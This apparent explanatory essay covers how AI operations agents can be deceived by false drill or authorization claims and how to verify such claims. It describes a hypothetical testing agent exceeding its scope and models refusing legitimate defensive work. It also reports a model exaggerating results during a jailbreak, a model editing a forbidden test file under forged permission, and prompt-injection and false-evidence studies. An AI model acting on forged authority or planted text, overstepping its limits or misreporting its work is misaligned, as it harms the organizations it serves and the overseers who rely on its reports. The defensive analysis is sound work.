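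At 11:40, the testing agent's machine creates an administrator account on a server that stores software for both the practice copy and the real shop. The permission doesn't cover this server, and the test doesn't need the account. An agent that asked only who was responsible would continue to stand down, because the source hasn't changed. The operations agent instead suspends the new account at once, sends the raw records and the written limits to a second reviewer, and calls the security engineer who owns the test.

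The engineer answers at 11:48 and says, "That's just the pen test." The operations agent already knew that the test was the source, so it asks whether the engineer gave the testing agent permission to create an administrator account on the software server. The engineer isn't sure and wants to look at the test plan.

By 12:10 nobody has shown that the account was within the limits, so the operations agent uses the test's stop control. At 12:25 the engineer learns that the testing agent had found a real flaw in the software server and used it without permission. The shop has lost an afternoon of testing, but it can fix the flaw and tighten the limits before running the test again.

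Suppose instead that somebody had forgotten to send the operations agent a signed permission for the software server, and the engineer found it. The agent would verify the permission, restore the account and let the test continue. It would also record the wider limits in a new note, so that later that afternoon it would question a login to the customer database but not an administrator account on that server.

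## Do false claims of authorization work on AI agents?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which hackers working for the Chinese state had its AI model, Claude, do most of the hacking. Claude is trained to refuse such work. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers got around this training by claiming to be employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and persuading the model that it was helping with defensive testing.

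The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check what it reported. Anthropic eventually noticed the activity and, over the next ten days, banned the accounts and notified affected organizations.

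So a false claim of permission can work on an AI agent in real use, but this case doesn't show how often. The hackers also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate, and Anthropic doesn't separate the effect of this tactic from that of the lie. Claude was also working for the people who lied to it, whereas an operations agent would more often meet such lies in logs, tickets and chat messages. There seems to be no public report of an intruder calling an attack a drill and getting a deployed operations agent to stop responding to it, and the evidence on operations agents comes from laboratories.

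### Planted text in telemetry

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an outsider could mislead operations agents by planting text in the telemetry they read. The tests ran on the three demonstration applications from the AIOpsLab benchmark: a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking site. The attacker had no account or inside knowledge and could use only the pages open to any visitor. The planted text gave a plausible but false cause for a fault and suggested a harmful remedy, such as going back to a software version with known security holes.

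The researchers tested every combination of the three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful remedies five times. The agent chose the attacker's remedy in 90% of the 180 trials. GPT-4.1 did so in 84% of its trials and the older GPT-4o in 96%. The attack also succeeded in 11 of 15 trials in which the agent checked the system on a schedule instead of responding to an alert.

Human reviewers might not catch these remedies, because the agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details, such as the exact version of the web server.

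*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that decoys add to the problem, because an intruder who can write to a decoy can leave any text there and expect a defender to read it. If the defender is an AI agent, the intruder can use the decoy to send it messages.

### Instructions and false evidence

Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten stock "ignore your previous instructions" commands on the combination that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and in more than half of these runs the agent recognized the text as an attack.

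A command in a log is suspicious because nobody has a good reason to put one there. A false diagnosis contains no command, but it gives the agent the cause it is looking for, and the agent then chooses the harmful action by itself. A false log line stating that a chaos experiment is running could work the same way, because standing down would be a sensible response if the agent believed it.

Pasquini and colleagues tested an attack that got agents to make bad repairs. They didn't test whether a false drill notice would get agents to leave a fault alone, so the 90% isn't an estimate of how often that would work.

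In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted text in 120 malicious log entries and had GPT-4o-mini label entries as harmless or malicious. The model never labeled an entry harmless when the planted text was a plain command, but it did 68% of the time when the text posed as a security manager's note saying the entry was approved. Three simple defenses reduced this to between 15% and 33%. The best was to mark each field as untrusted data and tell the model so, although its lead over the second best could be chance.

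The model did worse when it had to summarize an incident instead of choosing a label. Text that imitated the log's own formatting succeeded in 96% of undefended cases and in 38% when the researchers restricted the model to set answers. The undefended summaries usually left the attack out or played it down, and rarely described it as harmless, so a company that checks only for wrong labels would miss nearly all of these failures. The test used one small, older model that read artificial logs and could not act on them.

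Defenses against commands don't necessarily work against false evidence:

| Defense | Text posing as an instruction | Text posing as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to disregard commands in data | Probably why the stock commands nearly always failed | Little help, because there is no command to disregard |
| Detectors that scan for planted instructions | This is what they are for | Two missed every false diagnosis and a third caught 15% |
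| Replacing visitors' text with neutral labels | Works in every field it covers | Blocked every false diagnosis in the tests |
| A fixed list of permitted actions | Limits the damage | Limits harmful repairs, but the agent can still stand down |
| Outside software that checks authorization | Blocks actions that the sender isn't entitled to request | Exposes a false claim of permission, but not a false diagnosis |

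The detection figures come from Pasquini and colleagues, who tested products from Microsoft and Meta and a research tool called DataSentinel. They also built the defense that replaces visitors' text. Before the agent starts work, their software identifies which parts of the telemetry a visitor can write to, and it then replaces any text there with a label such as "User 12". The agents remained about as useful, solving 17 of 36 ordinary benchmark runs with the defense and 18 without it.

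This defense suits the shop's payment faults, where the agent rarely needs a visitor's exact words. It would also remove a false experiment notice that a stranger planted in the web logs. It doesn't cover lies that arrive another way, such as a chat message from a stolen account. An agent that investigates break-ins can't discard visitors' text so easily, because that text may be the attack.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) combines a filter that detects planted text with a fixed list of actions for agents that respond to security alerts. On a set of test attacks the researchers assembled, the filter raised detection from 25.0% to 94.5% and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean text. The model chooses an action from the list, and ordinary software writes the command and checks each part of it. In live tests, the model sometimes chose the wrong target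 or drifted from the intended action, and the software stopped both kinds of mistake.

Checking authorization outside the model works best. Kodathala reports that when a gateway did this check, attacks that forged authority failed on all 15 models tested. In a separate banking test, the gateway blocked all seven harmful requests, but also one legitimate first-time payment. The models could still be wrong about who was giving the orders, and the gateway protected only the actions that went through it.

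### When a claim loses its "unverified" label

A claim of authorization can become more convincing without an attacker's help. Suppose the shop's agent notes on a ticket that somebody has called the payment delay a drill, but that nobody has confirmed it. A second model then shortens the ticket for the next shift and reduces the note to "the payment delay is a drill", omitting that the claim was unconfirmed.

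In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) had eleven models each judge whether to approve 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to company data. Each action came with a note claiming that it was authorized. Qwen2.5-14B approved 9% of the actions when the note was marked as unverified and 98% when the mark was missing. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 6% and 99%. A few models approved nearly everything with or without the mark.

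Models often lose the mark in routine work. When Hu had five models shorten notes for storage, they dropped the mark's meaning in 36 to 90% of cases. When a claim passed through a chain of models, from the first proposal to the final check, the last model approved 57 to 81% of the risky actions.

Telling the final model to reject unverified claims helped with some models, but others still accepted the claims or began refusing legitimate requests too. Hu recommends storing the verification status as separate data attached to the claim, so that no model can lose it by rewording a sentence. Most of these models were small, and stronger ones may preserve the status more reliably, but a separate field takes so little work to add that a company needn't depend on them to do so.

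An agent that questions someone to verify a claim can also end up accepting the claim without proof. In Abbas and Xu (2026), *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, a user told five AI models that they were talking to one of their developers. All five rejected the unsupported claim. The user then asked each model to devise a test. Claude refused, and ChatGPT asked some questions but maintained that the answers couldn't prove identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama asked technical questions, graded the answers and accepted the claim, although the user had prepared the answers largely from public information.

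This was a small demonstration, and the three models didn't give the user any extra access. Still, it suggests that an operations agent shouldn't be left to decide for itself what counts as proof. An intruder who has spent a week inside the shop's network could answer detailed questions about its payment service. The agent should instead check the claim through a separate channel, such as a call to the system's owner.

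### Retests on recent models

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) tested forged permission on much newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model had to repair software but was forbidden to edit one test file. No correct repair could pass the test, so the model had a reason to break the rule. In some runs, a message falsely claimed that someone in charge had authorized the edit.

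The models edited the file in 3 of 52 runs with the forged message and in none of the 150 runs without it. GPT-5.6 Sol made two of the edits, and Gemini 3.8 Flash made one, which it undid on the next turn. Claude Fable 5.1 never made the edit. Sol made both of its edits in the seven runs where it had a full set of tools, and it seriously considered the edit in five of them. With more restrictive tools, it considered the edit in one of seven runs and didn't make it.

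That is far better than the older models did with planted telemetry, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Zhang's forged message contradicted a rule that the model had already received, whereas a false drill notice would do so only if the operator had written a rule against standing down because of a message alone. The operator should probably write one, in addition to checking authorization outside the model.

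Nobody seems to have published a test of either telemetry attack on current models. GPT-4.1's advantage over GPT-4o suggests that newer models would resist better, but we don't know by how much. An attacker who fails can also usually try again with different text.

### When safeguards refuse the defenders

A model that distrusts every claim of permission can block legitimate work. In July 2026, Hugging Face's security team was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents and wanted AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The requests contained large numbers of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

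The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the stolen credentials in the logs also stayed inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an incident, though it doesn't object to safeguards on commercial models.

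Some of these refusals are deliberate. According to The Stack, Anthropic acknowledged two weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure that it had set its cybersecurity safeguards to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused, so they may not have been Anthropic's. A company that sells a model to millions of people has to guard against the few who would use it for attacks, but its safeguards can also block defenders, who may discover this in the middle of an attack.

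Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes vague or watered-down answers. The refusal rate was 43.8% for requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% for malware analysis.

Stating that the work was authorized seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorization, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove the mention, the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models may have learned that attackers often claim to have permission. Part of the original gap may also exist because people mention authorization mainly when a request sounds alarming.

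These models date from 2024, and the students chatted with them directly rather than using operations agents. Campbell and colleagues expect refusals to do more harm in agents, since a person can reword a request while an agent may fail or even report the job as complete. Hugging Face's experience shows that the problem still existed in mid-2026.

Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that increasingly restrictive models slow down incident response and that organizations need more control over the AI they use for defense. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that security companies are already working around refusals by using several models and running open-weight ones themselves. This doesn't solve the problem of deception, because several of the open-weight models in Hu's tests approved almost anything that came with a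 claim of authorization.

### Why content doesn't reveal purpose

The hackers of 2025 gave Claude harmless-looking tasks and lied about their purpose. Hugging Face's investigators submitted dangerous-looking material for a good purpose. In both cases the safeguards had to infer the purpose from text, which can't establish it because an honest tester and a spy can send the same command with the same explanation.

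Giving more weight to what people say about themselves benefits liars, but if a model gives it less weight, honest defenders can't get help by explaining what they are doing. Making the model more cautious overall doesn't improve its ability to tell the two groups apart. In Hu's tests, the "unverified" mark made Llama-3.1-8B refuse risky actions more often, but it also cut its approval of safe ones from 70% to 40%.

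Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, show that a cover story can change whether a model complies. They gave three leading models two requests that differed only in the introduction. Both asked the model to collect files likely to contain passwords and then erase the records of doing so. All three models refused one request and carried out the other.

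Linder and colleagues propose judging a request by its technical substance and ignoring its stated purpose. A model's developer would consider how much of an attack the request would carry out, how much harm the attack could do and how much skill it takes, and weigh this against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make similar requests. The same request would then at least get the same answer, so an attacker would gain nothing from a better cover story.

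It wouldn't have fully solved either case, though. An investigator and an attacker can submit the same file of commands, so giving both the same answer will be wrong for one of them. An attacker can also divide the work into small steps that each look minor, as the hackers did in 2025. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend additional controls that assess many requests together.

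### Verified access for defenders

AI companies have started to check who the user is instead of guessing from the request. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a program with automated identity checks for individuals. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, the company later began expanding the program to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also released a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer legitimate security requests and can help analyze software without the source code.

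OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards". Poireault (2026) reports in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that OpenAI's access program gained two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue removes some of the usual safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives access to models built for cybersecurity.

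A verified-access program is an improvement because the evidence for a user's identity no longer comes from the conversation. The hackers of 2025 only had to say they worked for a security firm. Under such a program, they would have to pass an identity check, steal an account from someone who had, or recruit an insider. A state could do any of these, but each would be harder than making a false claim.

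OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* shows who is asking, but not whether they have permission to test a particular target. It still forbids verified users to steal data, create malware or carry out unauthorized tests. But a verified tester can have a contract with one company and attack another, and the model can't distinguish authorized from unauthorized targets without something like a signed authorization from the target's owner. *The waitlist is not the control* (Kale, 2026) makes the related criticism that a vendor's decision to admit a company doesn't mean the company is ready to use the model safely, so the company needs its own guardrails.

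Defenders also have to enroll before they need the access. OpenAI's program was already five months old when commercial models refused Hugging Face's investigators, so having such programs available didn't prevent the refusals. There seem to be no published figures on how much verified access reduces wrongful refusals, or on how many attackers get through the checks.

For an operations agent, these programs address only one of the two errors. They make the agent's model more likely to help analyze an attack, but they don't stop the agent from believing a false drill notice, because the company that runs the agent is already a legitimate customer.

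### A false drill notice at the shop

Suppose that on a Saturday night an intruder plants a false notice in a shop's web logs that a security exercise is under way, then uses a clerk's stolen account to copy files from the customer database. The shop's filter replaces the notice with a neutral label, so the agent never reads it.

At 23:12 the intruder uses the clerk's account to post in the company chat that the copying is part of a drill. The agent records the claim in the incident ticket. A separate field marks the claim as unverified, and only the software that checks authorizations can change that field. The software finds no valid token, so the agent suspends the account and pages the security engineer on call. The engineer receives the field with the summary, no matter how much a model has shortened the text.

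The agent then sends the intruder's commands to its usual model, which refuses to analyze them even though the shop enrolled in a verified-access program in the spring. Ordinary software treats the refusal as a failed step rather than a finished investigation, and passes the commands to an open-weight model on the shop's own servers. That model may be easier to fool, so the shop lets it read the evidence and report to the engineer, but not restore the account or close the incident.

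## How sure should an agent be before it leaves a fault alone?

The shop's agent ignored Saturday's drill notice because the notice had no valid signature. A signed notice might have changed the agent's response, although someone can steal a signing key and engineers can sign the wrong thing. No evidence rules out a mistake completely, so the shop has to decide how large a chance of one it will accept, based on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

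### The limit for standing down

Let p be the probability that the fault is real, M the loss from ignoring a real fault, and S the loss from spoiling an exercise. M and S are extra losses compared with the right decision, so M excludes damage that even a prompt repair couldn't prevent.

If the agent stands down, it loses M whenever the fault is real, so its expected loss (the average over many similar cases) is p × M. If it repairs, it loses S whenever the fault is sanctioned, for an expected loss of (1 − p) × S. Standing down is therefore better when

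p × M < (1 − p) × S

which rearranges to

p < S / (S + M)

Suppose that ignoring a real payment fault would cost the shop $100,000 in lost sales, and that repeating Tuesday's experiment would cost $2,000. The limit is 2,000 / 102,000, or about 2%, so the agent should stand down only if it is at least 98% sure that the fault is sanctioned. (All the costs and probabilities for the shop are illustrative.)

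Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. B corresponds to M and H to S. At the shop, M is 50 times S, so the threshold is 1/51, the same 2%.

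Intuition can give a very different answer from calculation. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the few studies of this threshold for tuberculosis. The calculated threshold was around 2–3%, but most doctors said they wouldn't treat a patient whose probability of disease was below 20–50%. One possible reason is that doctors give more weight to a death caused by their treatment than to one caused by the disease. An engineer who picks a limit by feel could make a similar mistake, so it's better to write down M and S first.

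### What a drill notice is worth

Imagine 1,000 faults like Tuesday's, of which 100 are sanctioned and 900 are real. An unsigned drill notice accompanies 90% of the sanctioned faults. It also accompanies 2% of the real ones, perhaps because someone guessed wrong or left an old notice in place. The agent therefore sees the notice with 90 sanctioned faults and 18 real ones. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

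P(real, given the notice) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 16.7%

The notice has lowered the chance of a real fault from 90% to 16.7%, but that is still more than eight times the limit, so the agent shouldn't leave the fault alone.

Suppose the agent instead finds a signed record, which also accompanies 90% of sanctioned faults but only 0.01% of real ones. It would see the record with 90 sanctioned faults and, on average, 0.09 real ones. A fault with this record therefore has a 0.1% chance of being real, which is low enough for the agent to leave it alone.

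Attackers can make the unsigned notice useless by using it themselves. If it accompanies 90% of real faults too, the agent sees it with 90 sanctioned faults and 810 real ones. The chance that a fault is real is then 90%, the same as before the agent read the notice.

The answer also depends heavily on how common drills are, a factor people tend to neglect. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats an example from the security researcher Stefan Axelsson, in which a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Even if the test catches every case, only about one in 100 people it flags is sick.

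Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calculates that a detector wrongly flagging 0.37% of data packets would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour at one site, enough to occupy roughly 37,000 analysts on every shift. The calculation assumes that an analyst checks each alarm separately, which no real team would do, but it shows why a small error rate can still be far too high.

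At the shop, the same two pieces of evidence would mean different things at different rates of experimentation:

| Share of faults that are sanctioned | Chance the fault is real, with an unsigned notice | Chance the fault is real, with a signed record |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2.2% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.25% | 0.001% |

In the last row, even an unsigned notice meets the 2% limit. A company that experiments constantly would have the best statistical reason to believe such notices, so it would also be the most attractive target for forged ones.

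### Holding and verifying

The agent has a third choice. It can hold off for a few minutes, keep watching the fault, and verify the claim through a separate channel. Suppose this delay costs $500 if the fault is real and nothing if it is sanctioned. With an unsigned notice and a 16.7% chance of a real fault, the expected losses are:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stand down | 16.7% × $100,000 | $16,667 |
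| Repair | 83.3% × $2,000 | $1,667 |
| Hold and verify | 16.7% × $500 | $83 |

The expected loss is $83 only if somebody always gives the right answer in time. If the owner doesn't reply in 30% of cases and the agent then repairs the fault, it spoils 30% of the experiments and the expected loss rises to $583, which is still much lower than the expected loss from repairing at once.

Wrong answers are more expensive. If the owner mistakenly confirms 1% of real faults as drills, the expected loss rises from $83 to $250. At an error rate of about 9.5%, verifying is no better than repairing immediately.

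Verifying isn't worthwhile for every fault. When the agent has had no notice of an injected fault, the chance p that the fault is real is about 99%, so repairing at once has an expected loss of $22, compared with nearly $500 for waiting. In general, if S is the cost of repairing an injected fault and D is the cost of delaying the repair of a real one, the agent should repair at once when p is above S / (S + D), which is 80% here.

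Even with a signed record, an agent may have reason to ask an engineer. If it leaves the fault alone with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is $100, so it is worth spending $20 of an engineer's time to get a reliable answer.

In medicine, too, a test is worth doing before treatment only when the probability of disease falls within a certain range. De Rooij and colleagues report thresholds from a study that gave doctors hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For stable hospital patients, the test was useful when the probability of disease was between 8.2% and 97%. For unstable patients, the range was 0.08% to 23%, because doctors were willing to treat someone in danger on much weaker evidence.

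### Where the answer changes

The best choice can change even if the chance of a real fault stays at 16.7%:

| Case | What changes | Stand down | Repair or contain | Hold and verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's delay | Nothing | $16,667 | $1,667 | **$83** |
| Fast-spreading attack | Waiting costs $50,000 | $16,667 | **$1,667** | $8,333 |
| Safety-critical system | Ignoring a real fault costs $10 million; waiting costs $100,000 | $1,666,667 | **$1,667** | $16,667 |
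| Costly annual exercise | Spoiling it costs $200,000 | $16,667 | $166,667 | **$83** |
| Frequent automated experiment | Spoiling it costs $20 | $16,667 | **$17** | $83 |

In a fast-spreading attack, the agent should act without waiting. At these odds, waiting is worthwhile only if it costs less than $10,000. Acting immediately costs even less if the agent can easily undo the step, such as suspending an account.

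For the safety-critical system, the limit for leaving a fault alone falls to 0.02%, so even the signed record's 0.1% is too high. Engineers who test such a system should probably have people watching throughout, ready to end the exercise.

With the annual exercise, the limit rises to 67%. If the agent could only stand down or repair, then under the formula it would stand down on an unsigned notice, and an attacker who knew the date could exploit that. But verifying is far better than either option, and a company that spends so much on an exercise can afford to keep someone on duty to answer the agent's questions.

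Frequent automated experiments affect the calculation in two ways. They are cheap to repeat, which lowers the limit to 0.02%, but they also make it likelier that any given fault is sanctioned. If 90% of faults are sanctioned, a signed record leaves an expected loss of about $1 from standing down, compared with $20 from repairing. The agent should stand down without asking anyone. (The $20 covers the loss of one experiment, not of the whole programme.)

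### Who should do the calculation

The shop could put M and S in the agent's instructions and let it decide, or have ordinary software compare a probability with the limit. The evidence mostly favors using software, but it comes from language models answering questions and making simple choices, not from operations agents.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or decline difficult questions and varied the penalty for a wrong answer. The models almost never declined, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one. When the researchers instead decided whether to answer or decline by applying the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence, all ten models scored better on the hardest set of questions.

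An agent that often holds back isn't necessarily following the limit either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models that had to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. Adding a line that restricted replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20% to 91%, but with it in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. Applying the threshold outside the model worked better in some tests, but could do worse when Moon set it up on one collection of questions and used it on another. The shop should therefore check its probabilities against its own faults.

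Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, used the same formula as the shop. When six small models gave a probability and a decision without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. The models also rarely detected when the researchers left out one of the costs. Training greatly reduced both problems.

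Stronger models do better at weighing one kind of error against another. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), models decided which patients needed emergency care after being told how many times worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary referral. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely. Claude Fable 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough at extremes such as 100 to 1, which matters because the shop's ratio is 50 to 1. When no ratio was stated, the ratios implied by the models' decisions varied widely, so it's worth telling the agent the ratio even if software makes the final comparison.

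Greater capability doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models on questions with different penalties for wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but its penalty-weighted score was slightly lower because it answered too many questions it should have declined.

The shop also shouldn't use the agent's confidence as p. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents with a 22% success rate predicted a 77% success rate. It is better to estimate p from the shop's own records of how often each kind of evidence accompanied drills and real faults.

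That history may be too short to show that a probability is very small. Suppose the 900 real faults all occurred in one year and none came with a false signed record. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the true rate of false records could still be as high as 0.33%. With the shop's other numbers, standing down is worthwhile only if the rate is below 0.2%, so a year without a false record isn't enough evidence to justify it.

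### How frequent drills change responders

Signal detection theory describes how people or machines pick out important events from unimportant ones. It separates their ability to tell the two apart from their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before raising the alarm. Frequent drills can shift the criterion without making anyone better at recognizing a real fault.

*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of alarm fatigue, in which repeated alarms make people less responsive. One study reported 150 to 400 alarms a day, most of them false, and 93% of its nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The review also describes deaths after nurses missed alarms or staff switched them off.

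Technical teams have the same problem. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a survey in which two-thirds of security operations teams couldn't keep up with their alerts. Computer Weekly reports that 13% of respondents to a survey by the software company Splunk deliberately ignored or suppressed alerts.

But some drills make people more alert. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching X-ray images miss a larger share of the threats when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. Many airports therefore insert fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags.

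Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar method on students looking for a rare letter T among Ls. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra ones and pointed each out afterwards. The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the extra ones, so drills that only ever slow down payments may do little to help staff notice a stolen password.

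The effect of a drill seems to depend on the response it rewards. An airport screener should report a fake weapon just like a real one, so each fake is practice in raising the alarm. An engineer who gets an alert and then learns that it was only an experiment has practiced ignoring it. Companies should keep alerts from routine chaos experiments away from the people on call, and page them for drills that require a response.

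An agent that learns from past incidents may come to treat payment delays as drills, even though software doesn't get tired. If most of the delays are drills, a lower estimate of p is correct, but the agent could miss a real outage if it also stops looking for evidence of one. The alarm studies tested people, so they can't show how often an agent would do this.

Fatigue can make verification less reliable, just as it can with approval requests. If the engineer who answers the agent's questions mistakes more than 9.5% of real faults for injected ones, the agent would do better to repair at once than to ask. The agent should ask only when the answer could change what it does.

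### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that M doesn't depend on the evidence. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the medical version likewise requires the probabilities and losses to be independent. They aren't independent at the shop, because a real fault with a forged record is probably an attack, and attacks tend to cost more than ordinary outages. If M is $5 million for such faults, the limit drops to 0.04%, and the signed record's 0.1% is now above it.

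Evidence can also look stronger than it is. Suppose the agent finds one unsigned notice in a ticket and another in the company chat. If the two are independent, the second lowers the chance of a real fault from 16.7% to 0.4%, which is low enough for the agent to leave the fault alone. But if someone copied the chat message from the ticket, it adds no evidence and the chance is still 16.7%.

A second AI model's opinion has the same weakness. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, three models agreed 87% of the time on whether a coding attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions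 were right. Asking the models to look for bugs reduced agreement to 44% and raised the accuracy of the shared predictions to 38%.

The formula treats each fault separately, but mistakes can happen together. For example, an intruder with one stolen key could make the agent ignore faults in 20 services on the same afternoon. A company that could survive one $100,000 loss might not survive 20 at once, so it should limit how many faults its agent may leave alone at the same time.

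The probabilities can change too, because the 0.01% rate for false signed records may rise once attackers learn that the agent stands down for them. At 0.2%, or one real fault in 500, standing down is no longer worthwhile. The shop can make a stolen key less useful by having the agent phone the owner about a random tenth of signed records, since an intruder can't know in advance which ones it will check. At $20 a call, this adds an average of $2 to each experiment.
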